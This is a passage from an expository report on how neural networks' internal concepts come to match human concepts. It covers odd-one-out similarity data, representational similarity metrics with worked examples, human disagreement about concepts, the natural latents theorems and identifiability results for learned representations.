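# Learned concept alignment: how a model's internal concepts come to match human concepts

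## What it means for a model's concepts to match human concepts

Concept alignment is the degree to which the concepts of an artificial neural network match those of people. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, that training on examples sets. During training, the network comes to sort things into categories that nobody specified in advance, and only some of these are close to human categories. Cognitive scientists study the match because they use networks as models of the mind. AI safety researchers have a more practical reason, which is that people instruct machines in human words, and the instructions work only if the words pick out roughly the same things for the machine as they do for people.

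An odd-one-out test with three photographs can reveal mismatches between a model's concepts and people's. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most vision models (networks that take images as input) pick the cat. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) attributes the models' answer to superficial features such as background colour and texture. On an easier set, a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, people and models both pick the cake. On some sets people disagree with one another, so a model's answer can hardly count as a mistake. The clearest mismatches are those where people agree with one another and the model's answer differs, as with the starfish.

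### Concepts, representations and training

In this report, a concept is whatever lets a person or a model treat different things as the same kind of thing and draw inferences from that. Someone with the concept of a cat can recognise a cat of an unfamiliar breed and will expect it to purr. The definition doesn't specify what a concept is made of, because psychology has no complete account of that even for people.

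When an image or a sentence enters a network, each layer computes a list of numbers, called a vector, which is that layer's representation of the input. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) stacks the vectors for many inputs into a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. Each row is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and inputs that the network treats alike tend to lie close together. A feature is a direction in that space, or a single neuron, that responds to one recognisable property, such as fur.

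A network represents each photograph of a cat as a vector. Its concept of a cat shows up in how many such vectors are positioned relative to one another and to the vectors for everything else, and in what the later layers compute from them, so no single photograph's vector is the concept.

Training shapes a model's concepts in stages. Pretraining starts from random weights. A language model receives a huge body of text and assigns probabilities to the possible next words at each position, and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to make the actual next word more probable. Vision models pretrain on other objectives, such as naming the object in a labelled photograph or pairing photographs with their captions. Instruction tuning keeps the next-word objective but replaces the general text with examples of instructions and good answers. It seems to change a model's categories as well as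 its style of answering. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared 77 models and found that members of a semantic category lay closer together in the instruction-tuned ones. In preference tuning, a person or another model judges which of two answers is better, and the weights shift to make answers like the preferred one more probable. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model makes many attempts at, say, a programming problem, an automatic check marks them, and the weights shift to make attempts like the successful ones more probable. It is less clear how much this changes existing concepts. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that online reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own fresh attempts, causes less forgetting than training on fixed examples. This hints that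 it changes concepts only a little, though measuring whether a model keeps a skill is different from measuring whether it keeps a concept.

None of these objectives mentions internal categories. Training scores what comes out of the network, and the categories form as a by-product.

### Three senses of a match

When someone claims that a model "has" the human concept of a bird, the claim could mean at least three things.

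A model's concept could match a human concept by having the same members, so that the same things fall under both. We can test this by showing a person and a model many animals and comparing the labels they give.

Matching could mean that a person and a model treat the same things as similar. They might agree on the label of every animal and still differ here, if the person groups penguins with puffins and the model groups them with magpies because both are black and white. The starfish question tests similarity, and neither answer to it requires a label.

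Matching could also mean that a concept plays the same role in the model's inferences and actions as it does in a person's. For example, a person who learns that an unfamiliar animal is a bird expects it to lay eggs and build a nest, and hesitates to leave it alone with a cat.

A model's concept can match a human's in some of these ways but not others. Suppose a company builds an assistant for people who gather wild mushrooms. It labels any mushroom in the region poisonous exactly when an expert would, and its judgments of which mushrooms resemble each other also fit the expert's. A user photographs a basket of mushrooms, and the assistant correctly labels two of them poisonous. The user then asks for a soup recipe that uses up the basket, and the assistant's recipe includes all of them. Its concept of "poisonous" matches the expert's in membership and similarity but not in role, because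 the expert would leave poisonous mushrooms out of the soup. A nervous beginner who counts a dozen harmless species as poisonous, and keeps them all out of the pot, has a concept that matches the expert's in role but not in membership.

Evidence for one sense is therefore weak evidence for another. Klabunde and colleagues make a related point about comparing two networks. If the outputs differ, the representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification step alone explains the gap. But two networks can give the same outputs from quite different representations, and they may agree on one set of inputs only because those inputs were easy. Similar representations also do not guarantee similar behaviour.

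Most metrics in this field measure similarity, largely because it is convenient. Researchers can compare any set of items without agreeing on a list of labels, and they can calculate similarity directly from a network's vectors. There is no standard test of comparable size for the role a concept plays, although role is what matters to someone relying on the model.

### The odd-one-out data

The usual source of human similarity judgments about objects is THINGS, a collection covering 1,854 object concepts, such as spaghetti and feet, chosen to represent the nameable things of American English. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, asked workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to pick the odd one out of three object photographs. The workers were paid ten cents per twenty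 choices and typically took just under three seconds per choice. The team discarded about 15% of the data, from people who answered too quickly or too repetitively or who gave contradictory personal details. This left 4.70 million judgments from 12,340 people.

People are asked to compare three objects rather than two because a question like "how similar are a cat and a fox, from one to ten?" leaves each person to invent a scale. A third object supplies the context. People group the cat with the fox when the third object is a starfish, but may not when it is a wolf. Averaging the choices over many third objects gives a general similarity for each pair. There are 1.06 billion possible triplets of 1,854 objects, so even 4.7 million judgments cover under half a percent of them. Hebart and colleagues filled the gaps by fitting a statistical model that gives every object a position on 66 dimensions,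 most of them easy to name (colourful, animal-related, and so on). The model correctly predicts about 64% of choices not used to fit it, compared with 33% for guessing.

The instructions told people to attend to the object but didn't say what makes one odd. That helps reveal people's own priorities, but it is also a limitation, because two sensible people may use different criteria. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, a study using 190 of the THINGS objects, separates three criteria that a single similarity score combines: how objects look, what they are, and the settings in which they appear.

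To get an answer from a vision model, researchers usually do not ask it anything. They take its vectors for the three images and compute the cosine similarity of each pair,

$$s_{ij}=\frac{x_i\cdot x_j}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert x_j\rVert},$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The pair with the highest value stays together, and the remaining image is the model's odd one out. The model's accuracy, as *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) defines it, is the share of triplets on which this answer is the human one. With language models it is possible simply to put the question in words. Studdiford and colleagues did so in a slightly different form, asking which of two items is more like a third, and built each model's similarity space from 35,000 of its replies.

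No model can score 100% on THINGS, because people don't always agree. If seven people in ten pick the starfish, a model that answers "starfish" matches those seven, and no other fixed answer does better. The noise ceiling is this best possible score averaged over many triplets. Hebart and colleagues estimated it at about 68% by showing the same sets of 1,000 triplets to many people.

A model's score means little without the ceiling for comparison. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) trained a vision model on THINGS judgments, and it scored 61.7%. That is about 85% of the way from the guessing rate of 33.3% to the ceiling they used, 66.67%.

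The ceiling also depends on what the model's answers are compared with. On a newer set of triplets drawn from very different categories, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that people agreed with one another 61.92% of the time, while several of their models scored between 65% and 69%. The models could exceed the human figure because the team scored them against the majority answer for each triplet, which varies less than any one person's answer.

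### Four scores, and what each leaves out

The odd-one-out score uses triplets. Four other scores that recur in the literature use two vectors for each of $n$ items, $x_i$ from one system and $y_i$ from the other. These vectors form the rows of two tables, $X$ and $Y$. We assume each column's average has been subtracted, so that only differences between items count. One of the systems may be human, represented by a set of positions such as those along the 66 dimensions fitted to the THINGS choices.

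Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances. For each system, list the distance between every pair of items, which gives $m=n(n-1)/2$ numbers. Then rank each list from closest pair to farthest and correlate the rankings:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\rho(d_X,d_Y)=1-\frac{6\sum_{p}(r_p-s_p)^2}{m(m^2-1)},$$

where $r_p$ and $s_p$ are the ranks of pair $p$ in the two lists. (The right-hand form holds when there are no ties.) The score is 1 if both systems order the pairs identically and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Because only distances enter, the two systems need not share anything else. As Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, explain, this is what lets the method compare a computer model with a brain region, or brain recordings with behaviour.

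Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares similarities without reducing them to ranks. Its most common version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The formula is less opaque than it looks. For each system, make an $n$-by-$n$ table of how similar each item is to each other item, and treat the whole table as one long vector. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two long vectors, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) puts it, and runs from 0 to 1. RSA and CKA are close relatives, a point that *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) makes: both test whether two tables of item-by-item relations agree.

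Neighbour overlap keeps only the closest relations. Let $N_X(i)$ be the $k$ items nearest to item $i$ in the first system and $N_Y(i)$ the $k$ nearest in the second. The score is the average share they have in common:

$$\mathrm{overlap}_k(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

Two unrelated systems will still share some neighbours by luck, on average a fraction $k/(n-1)$.

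The Procrustes fit works on the points themselves. It rotates (and if necessary reflects) one cloud of points until it lies as nearly as possible on top of the other, and then measures what is left over. Studdiford and colleagues also allow a uniform rescaling $c$ and report

$$R^2=1-\frac{\min_{c,Q}\lVert Y-cXQ\rVert_F^2}{\lVert Y\rVert_F^2},$$

where $Q$ ranges over rotations and reflections and $Y$ holds the human positions. An $R^2$ of 0.6 means that the model's layout, suitably turned, accounts for 60% of the variation in the human one. The two clouds must have the same number of dimensions.

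All four scores allow for some differences in coordinates, because neuron 12 in one network need not do the same job as neuron 12 in another. A score that compared networks neuron by neuron would miss most real agreement. Klabunde and colleagues describe a dispute over how much difference to allow. Raghu and colleagues held that a score should ignore any invertible linear change, including uneven stretching, because the next layer of the network could undo it. Kornblith and colleagues, who introduced CKA for networks, objected that this allows too much. When a layer has more neurons than there are test items, as is often the case, such a score treats nearly any two representations as equivalent. CKA and the Procrustes fit follow the stricter view, ignoring rotation but not uneven stretching. A "similarity of 0.8" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which score was used. The size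 of the networks also matters, because *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks can get higher raw scores by chance alone.

### A score by hand

In an invented example, a person and a model judge the similarity of each of the six pairs among four photographs, which show a yellow dog, a grey wolf, a grey cat and a truck. Both set the truck apart from the animals, but the person compares the animals by kinship and build, while the model compares them by colour.

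| Pair | Person's distance | Person's rank | Model's distance | Model's rank | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–wolf | 0.20 | 1 | 0.40 | 3 | 4 |
| dog–cat | 0.35 | 2 | 0.30 | 2 | 0 |
| wolf–cat | 0.45 | 3 | 0.10 | 1 | 4 |
| dog–truck | 0.85 | 4 | 0.70 | 4 | 0 |
| cat–truck | 0.90 | 5 | 0.75 | 5 | 0 |
| wolf–truck | 0.95 | 6 | 0.80 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 8. With $m=6$, the RSA score is $1-(6\times 8)/(6\times 35)=1-48/210$, or about 0.77. That would count as strong agreement in most papers.

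For the three animal pairs alone, the person's order is exactly the reverse of the model's, so the same calculation gives −1. Neighbour overlap is also low. With $k=1$, the dog's nearest neighbour is the wolf for the person and the cat for the model. The nearest neighbours of the wolf and the cat also differ between the person and the model, and only the truck keeps the same one, the dog. The overlap is therefore 1 in 4, slightly below the 1 in 3 expected by chance. On the odd-one-out task, the person and the model would agree on the three of the four triplets that contain the truck.

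The same two systems can therefore score 0.77, 0.75, 0.25 or −1, depending on how they are compared, and all four calculations are correct. The person and the model both separate animals from vehicles but share no finer distinctions. RSA gives a high score because half the pairs in the table contain an animal and a vehicle. In a realistic sample, the proportion of pairs that span broad categories is far higher. THINGS has 27 broad categories, and if they were equal in size, about 26 in every 27 pairs would join objects from different categories. Almost any system worth testing places a banjo far from a lion, and an RSA score over all of THINGS is based mainly on comparisons like that.

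Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment across Large Language Models*, simulated two systems that each arranged 20 points in five groups. When the groups were arranged the same way but the members within each group were shuffled, RSA was 0.93 over all pairs and −0.16 over nearest neighbours alone. When the layout within each group was kept but the groups were moved around, RSA over all pairs fell to 0.14, while agreement among close neighbours was perfect. They calculated the nearest-neighbour figure with their own version of RSA, which keeps the ranks from the full list but gives weight only to nearby pairs. This version is useful because a CKA of 0.6 and a neighbour overlap of 0.3, for example, are on different scales and can't be compared directly to tell whether agreement is better at the broad level.

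Failures at the broad level occur in real models. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that a standard image classifier internally represents lizards as similar to certain plants and fruits, which resemble them in texture, colour or background. A score computed only on lizards would not detect this error.

### Whose concepts?

"Human concepts" has so far meant the pooled choices of several thousand American-English speakers on a crowdsourcing site. Pooling is harmless if people share the same concepts and differ only through slips and inattention, but the THINGS data cast doubt on that. When Hebart and colleagues showed the same person the same triplet twice, they estimated a ceiling of about 86%, compared with 68% between people. The 86% is an upper bound, because the repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later and some people will have remembered their answer. Even so, a good part of the variation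 counted as noise looks like stable disagreement between people.

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, measured how much people disagree about concepts. They asked 1,799 people 36 questions each about a single target, either a common animal or an American politician. The questions took the form "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" They asked every question twice, and people repeated their answer 88% of the time. Two people picked at random gave the same answer 50% of the time on average.

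Reading that 50% as a coin toss is unreliable, because the measure cannot be plain pairwise agreement. The questions had two options, so if a share $p$ of people choose one of them, two random people agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is never below one half. Yet the reported figures for single concepts go as low as 33%.

The rest of the study does not depend on it. Marti and colleagues also used a clustering method to group people who answered alike. The method favors few groups and allows for the 12% of answers that people changed. In samples of about a hundred people, they found between 5 and 13 versions of each animal concept, and between 9 and 19 for politicians. A second experiment, with different questions ("Is a finch smart?") and a thousand new participants, produced similar numbers. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, but there was no such agreement on whether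 they are graceful. People were also poor at judging how many others agreed with them. Over most of the range of actual agreement, they expected about two thirds of others to share their answer, even when almost nobody did.

A model fitted to the average of such a population may not match any actual person very well. Researchers also have to choose between ordinary and expert concepts. In 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that a tomato counts as a vegetable for tax purposes, because the law should follow the ordinary meaning of the word rather than the botanical one. A model that classifies tomatoes as fruit matches the botanical concept but not the ordinary one, and no similarity score can determine which it ought to match. The target might also include the variation among people's concepts. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, used ten language models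 to simulate populations of individuals, partly with questions like those about the finch. None of the models came near human diversity, and the preference-tuned ones generally showed less of it than their counterparts without preference tuning.

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest claim for the importance of matching human concepts. Most discussion of AI alignment concerns values, or how to build systems that want what people want. Rane and colleagues argue that concepts must come first, because people state and apply their values in terms of concepts. For example, a young child who watches juice go from a short glass into a tall one believes that there is now more of it. The child and an adult may both want fair shares and still disagree about which glasses hold equal amounts, because the child lacks the adult's concept of volume. Rane and colleagues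 also borrow W. V. O. Quine's example of a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean the rabbit, a stage in the rabbit's life or an attached part of a rabbit, and all the evidence fits each reading. Similarly, a model's fluent English does not show that its words express human concepts. The argument is persuasive, but the findings on human disagreement limit how closely it can require concepts to match. People with measurably different concepts of a seal still agree on laws about seals. Agreement on values requires only enough overlap in concepts for the decision at hand, and Rane and colleagues set their own standard at about that level, asking that conversation with a machine work as well as conversation between people. Even that standard is harder to meet for a system that infers people's values from their actions, since it must infer their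 concepts from the same actions.

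## Proofs about when two learners must share concepts

Quine's rabbit is one case of a wider problem, which is that two models can make exactly the same predictions about the world and be built quite differently inside. A machine that predicts as well as a person may therefore still lack the person's concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) trace this version of the problem to a 1975 article by Quine and ask which extra conditions would rule it out.

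Two people can make the same predictions from different explanations. In an invented example, a publisher prints a newspaper in a Leeds edition and a Bristol edition. Both carry the same national pages, while separate staffs write the local pages independently of each other and of the national news. One reader thinks a national newsroom sends its pages to both cities. Another thinks the Leeds staff write their whole edition and Bristol copies the national pages. Both readers predict the same papers with the same probabilities, so future editions can't show which explanation is right.

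A related problem arises in factor analysis, which psychologists use to infer a hidden trait, such as verbal ability, from a set of test scores. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, uses the factor model as a minimal stand-in for generative neural networks. Even if the analyst knows the number of factors and has fixed their rotation, the hidden factors remain partly undetermined.

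### The natural abstraction hypothesis

In practice, learners seem to do much better than this. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies pick up a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing it. Wentworth and Lorell also cite signs that networks contain concepts people recognise, and that separately trained networks resemble one another.

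According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, this agreement comes from the structure of the world. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, developed the hypothesis in posts on the forum LessWrong, and by 2021 had split it into three claims. The first is that the information about a physical system that matters far away from it fits into a summary much smaller than a full description of the system. The second is that the concepts people use every day are such summaries. The third is that a wide variety of minds would learn roughly the same summaries. If all three are true, a system trained only to predict will acquire many human concepts without being taught them. The claims can also fail separately. For example, the world might have good summaries that machines find but people don't use.

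The natural latents theorem replaces the vague terms "roughly" and "a wide variety" with exact conditions for part of the last claim.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each build a probabilistic model of the same data. The data come in two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as two editions of a newspaper. Each model includes a latent, a variable the agent assumes exists but doesn't observe. Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every possible pair of observations. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, meaning that knowing the value of his is enough to work out hers.

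The answer involves two conditions. Mediation requires a latent $\Lambda$ to explain all the dependence between the parts, so that they are independent given its value:

$$P(x_1,x_2\mid\lambda)=P(x_1\mid\lambda)\,P(x_2\mid\lambda).$$

Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' latents meet this condition, since a latent is usually meant to explain why the parts vary together. Redundancy requires that the latent can be determined from either part alone, so that $\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. A natural latent satisfies both conditions.

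| Candidate latent | Explains all dependence between the editions? | Readable from either edition alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The national front page | No | Yes |
| The whole Leeds edition | Yes | No |
| All the national pages | Yes | Yes |

The core theorem is that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy. Intuitively, whatever the two parts have in common must pass through the mediator, and a redundant latent is something they have in common. For latents with discrete values the algebra is short. Let $\Lambda$ satisfy mediation, let $\Lambda'=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$, and fix a value $\lambda$. Then

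$$P(\Lambda'=a\mid\lambda)=P(f_1(X_1)=a\mid\lambda)\,P(f_2(X_2)=a\mid\lambda)=P(\Lambda'=a\mid\lambda)^2.$$

The first step holds because $\Lambda'=a$ means that both functions equal $a$, and the parts are independent given $\lambda$. Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so every value of $\Lambda'$ has probability 0 or 1 given $\lambda$. This means that $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$.

A natural latent therefore gives Alice the guarantee she wants. Her latent is redundant and Bob's is a mediator, so his determines hers. If both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other, and the two differ only in how they label the values.

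Naturalness is also necessary. Bob may use any mediator, and the Leeds edition is one, because someone who has it can learn nothing more about it from the Bristol edition. If Bob's latent is the Leeds edition, Alice's must be a function of that edition. Bob could also use the Bristol edition, so Alice's latent must be a function of that too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition. The argument depends on Alice wanting a guarantee that holds whichever mediator Bob uses. Many actual minds may share a concept that fails the conditions, but no theorem of this form guarantees this.

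The standard physical example is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container, with two chunks some distance apart, each small but containing a great many molecules. Measuring either chunk gives almost the same temperature, so redundancy nearly holds. Molecular motion is chaotic, so given the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk carries almost no information about the other, and mediation nearly holds too. If a physicist from another planet had the same expectations about the gas, any variable they used to explain why distant chunks vary together would also determine the temperature.

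The conditions hold only approximately, so the theorem must allow for error. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If mediation fails by $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ and redundancy fails by at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ for each part, then knowing the mediator leaves at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}}+2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty about the redundant latent.

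In the worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes the median (in effect, which side came up more often), then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. Every bias is equally likely beforehand. The flips are independent given the bias, so $\epsilon_{\text{med}}=0$. The two medians nearly always agree, and someone who has seen only the second batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from coins with a bias very close to one half. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. This bound is cautious, since a direct calculation with the usual normal approximation gives about 0.04 bits.

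### How much the premises demand

The least realistic premise is that the two learners make exactly the same predictions. Mediation and redundancy need only hold approximately, but Alice and Bob must assign identical probabilities to the observations, which a person and a language model don't do. Wentworth and Lorell weaken the premise by requiring agreement only about $X_1$ and $X_2$, so two learners who disagree about chess could still meet it for the weather. An extension to nearly equal predictions looks feasible, because a natural latent is a function of the data and Bob could compute the same function under his own slightly different probabilities. The paper doesn't prove such an extension.

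The agents must also divide the data in the same way, because the choice of division can create or destroy a natural latent. If a librarian files the national pages from both cities in one drawer and the local pages in another, the contents of the two drawers are independent. The only natural latent between them is then a constant, so the concept of national news that the theorem guaranteed under the earlier division is lost. Physical space suggests an obvious way to divide a gas, but images are harder to divide. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate redundancy with small patches from a picture of a bike, each of which is supposed to reveal the bike's colour, but a patch that shows only a tyre does not.

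Many distributions have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the two parts obey some deterministic constraint and are independent given its value. Consider two fair coins that land the same way nine times in ten. Neither coin reveals anything about the other with certainty, so the only latent readable from both is a constant, which explains none of the dependence. Allowing approximate latents doesn't help much. A constant leaves 0.53 bits of dependence unexplained, and a latent that copies one coin leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty for someone who sees only the other. Both errors are around half of the one bit that each coin carries. Much of what people categorise looks more like these coins than like a gas, since symptoms of a disease tend to occur together and siblings tend to look alike, with exceptions. It is an empirical question whether "bird" is close to a natural latent over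 some division of the world that people and machines share.

Even where a natural latent exists, the guarantee covers only what information a learner's latent contains, not how it represents that information. Bob's latent may be the raw Leeds edition, from which someone would still have to extract the national pages. By that standard, a stored photograph "has" the concept of a cat if its pixels determine whether it shows a cat. Wentworth and Lorell expect real learners to do better, because a natural latent is the smallest mediator (every other mediator contains at least its information) and a system with limited capacity benefits from dropping the rest. This is plausible, but they offer it as an intuition, not a theorem.

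### A withdrawn proof and its replacement

Strict redundancy is a demanding condition, and Wentworth and Lorell's earlier posts often used a weaker version. A reader of one post illustrated the weaker version with a bathroom, where the temperature helps to predict both whether the mirror is foggy and whether the person in front of it has goosebumps. Suppose that, given the temperature, the mirror and the skin carry no information about each other, and that someone who has seen either one would learn nothing more about the temperature from the other. The temperature is then a stochastic natural latent, even though neither observation reveals its exact value. A deterministic natural latent must be something that can be determined from either observation alone, such as whether the room is in the range where mirrors fog (assuming that goosebumps appear in about the same range).

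Deterministic natural latents give the clean translation guarantee, but stochastic ones are easier to find in data. Wentworth and Lorell therefore wanted to show that wherever an approximate stochastic latent exists, a deterministic one exists with comparable error. They announced a proof in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*.

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen set out to improve the proof's bound and, after about 20 hours, found a fatal flaw in one step, as they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). With Lorell's help, they strengthened their counterexamples until they had shown that the error in that step could grow without limit. Wentworth and Lorell couldn't repair the proof and withdrew it. Harwood and Gillen still believed the conjecture. In long numerical searches, the best deterministic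 latent never had more than about 1.82 times the error of the best stochastic one. They failed to prove the conjecture themselves and guessed that an automated theorem prover might manage it within a year or two.

Seven months later, in August 2026, Lorell, working with language models, completed a new proof and verified it in the proof-checking language Lean. A note at the top of the original post now points to it. The conjecture is therefore true, at least for a pair of observables with finitely many values. The proof's original constant was 1,771, which makes the guarantee very weak in practice. A stochastic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits ensures only that a deterministic one exists with an error below 17.7 bits. Others have since brought the constant under 100, and numerical work suggests that the true figure is near 2. The translation theorem in *Natural Latents* doesn't depend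 on the conjecture, because it uses the deterministic definition throughout.

### When equal predictions fix a network's representations

The theorem about Alice and Bob concerns idealised reasoners, whereas work on identifiability studies neural networks directly. A statistical model is identifiable if its predictions determine its parameters. The weights of a neural network are not identifiable, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) showed that the representations in the last layer are much more constrained.

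Their theorem covers a family of models that includes GPT-2, GPT-3 and many image classifiers. Such a model computes a vector $f(x)$ for the input $x$, stores a vector $g(y)$ for each possible answer $y$, and converts their products into probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}.$$

For a language model, $x$ is the text so far and $y$ is a candidate for the next token (a word or piece of a word). Now take a second model, with vectors $f'$ and $g'$, that gives the same probabilities everywhere. Divide the probability of one token, $y_A$, by that of another, $y_B$. The sum in the denominator cancels, and taking logarithms gives

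$$\big(g(y_A)-g(y_B)\big)\cdot f(x)=\big(g'(y_A)-g'(y_B)\big)\cdot f'(x).$$

Every pair of tokens supplies one equation like this. If the vectors have $M$ dimensions, choose $M$ pairs whose differences are linearly independent in both models, and make these differences the columns of two square matrices, $L$ and $L'$. The equations become $L^{\top}f(x)=L'^{\top}f'(x)$, and therefore

$$f(x)=A\,f'(x),\qquad A=(L^{\top})^{-1}L'^{\top}.$$

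The matrix $A$ is the same for every input, so a single linear map converts one model's last layer into the other's. Roeder and colleagues call the requirement for enough independent pairs the diversity condition. It needs at least $M+1$ possible answers. The smallest version of GPT-2 has enough answers, with about 50,000 tokens and 768-dimensional vectors.

If a weighted sum of one model's last-layer neurons tracks whether a sentence is in the past tense, a linear map between the models ensures that some weighted sum in the other model does so equally well. But the map may stretch some directions more than others, which changes how similar items are to each other. Suppose a model represents a cat as $(2,1)$, a fox as $(2,-1)$ and a starfish as $(-1,-1)$. The cat and the fox have the highest cosine similarity, 0.6, so the starfish is the odd one out. Now suppose we multiply the second coordinate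 of each vector by 4 and divide the second coordinate of every answer vector $g(y)$ by 4. The model's predictions stay exactly the same, but the similarity of the cat and the fox is now −0.6, that of the fox and the starfish is 0.76, and the cat is the odd one out. Two models could therefore agree on the probability of every word in every context and still give different answers on an odd-one-out task scored from the last layer.

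Roeder and colleagues also checked how closely real models approach the theorem's ideal. They ran about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2 and searched for the linear maps that best matched each pair of models. The models' last layers matched more closely than any of the three earlier layers tested, as the theory predicts. In smaller experiments with images, linear similarity rose with the amount of training data and the size of the network.

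### Nearly equal predictions

Separately trained networks never make exactly equal predictions, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that nearly equal predictions don't guarantee similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues construct two classifiers that favour the same answer for each input. In both, the inputs form a cluster around each answer, but the two classifiers arrange their clusters in different orders. As both classifiers became more confident, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their predictions, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. But the average correlation under the best linear matching, which would be 1 for equivalent representations, stayed at about 0.001.

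This is possible because KL divergence gives little weight to answers to which both models assign very low probability. For a photograph of a cat, one classifier might rate "dog" a thousand times more probable than "spaceship" and another might do the reverse. If all these probabilities are tiny, the disagreement barely affects the divergence. For the same reason, two models can get arbitrarily close to the best possible training loss and still have unrelated representations. A person's sense that cats are more like dogs than like spaceships corresponds to an ordering among wrong answers, and a low training loss does little to determine that ordering.

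Nielsen and colleagues found a milder version in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. In one network the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a linear correlation of only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem because the KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1, which means their predictions were rather different despite the similar losses. The team had also restricted the representations to two dimensions, which limits how many neighbours each cluster can have. Even so, trucks and automobiles were adjacent every time the team retrained the network.

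Similar predictions do ensure similar representations if the distance between predictions is measured more strictly, by comparing log-probabilities, so that differences on unlikely answers also count. Nielsen and colleagues proved that if this distance is at most $\epsilon$, the representations' dissimilarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most $2M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the number of dimensions. With 768 dimensions, the bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below about 0.00065, and even their CIFAR-10 networks with two-dimensional representations were too far apart for it to apply. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks made closer predictions by this measure and had more similar representations. Network size may therefore account for some of the agreement that the training objective alone doesn't ensure.

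These results concern the last layer, but much of what researchers call a model's concepts lies in earlier layers, which Nielsen and colleagues described as an open problem. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) proves that, in models whose outputs are identifiable, the intermediate layers are nearly identifiable too, up to a rigid transformation. A rigid transformation preserves distances, so this is closer to what similarity scores need than agreement up to a linear map. The paper also distinguishes two kinds of identifiability. Statistical identifiability means that training a model twice gives the same representation, apart from some simple transformation. Structural identifiability means that the representation corresponds to whatever actually generated the data. Two networks could have identical representations in the statistical sense and still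 both divide up the world in a way that no person would recognise.

### A definition that includes the person

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) model both the person and the machine mathematically in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*. In their model, hidden factors in the world produce an observation, such as an image. A machine encodes the image in variables $M_1,M_2,\dots$, and a person describes it with concepts $H_1,H_2,\dots$, such as colour and shape. The person's concepts need not be the factors that produced the image. For example, most people understand an apple's redness without knowing anything about the biology that ripened it.

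They define alignment through a game in which the person tries to attach names to the machine's variables. The person has a knob for each concept and can watch the machine's variables while turning it. The machine is aligned with the person if each of the variables it is meant to communicate with has the form

$$M_j=\mu_j\big(H_{\pi(j)},N_j\big),$$

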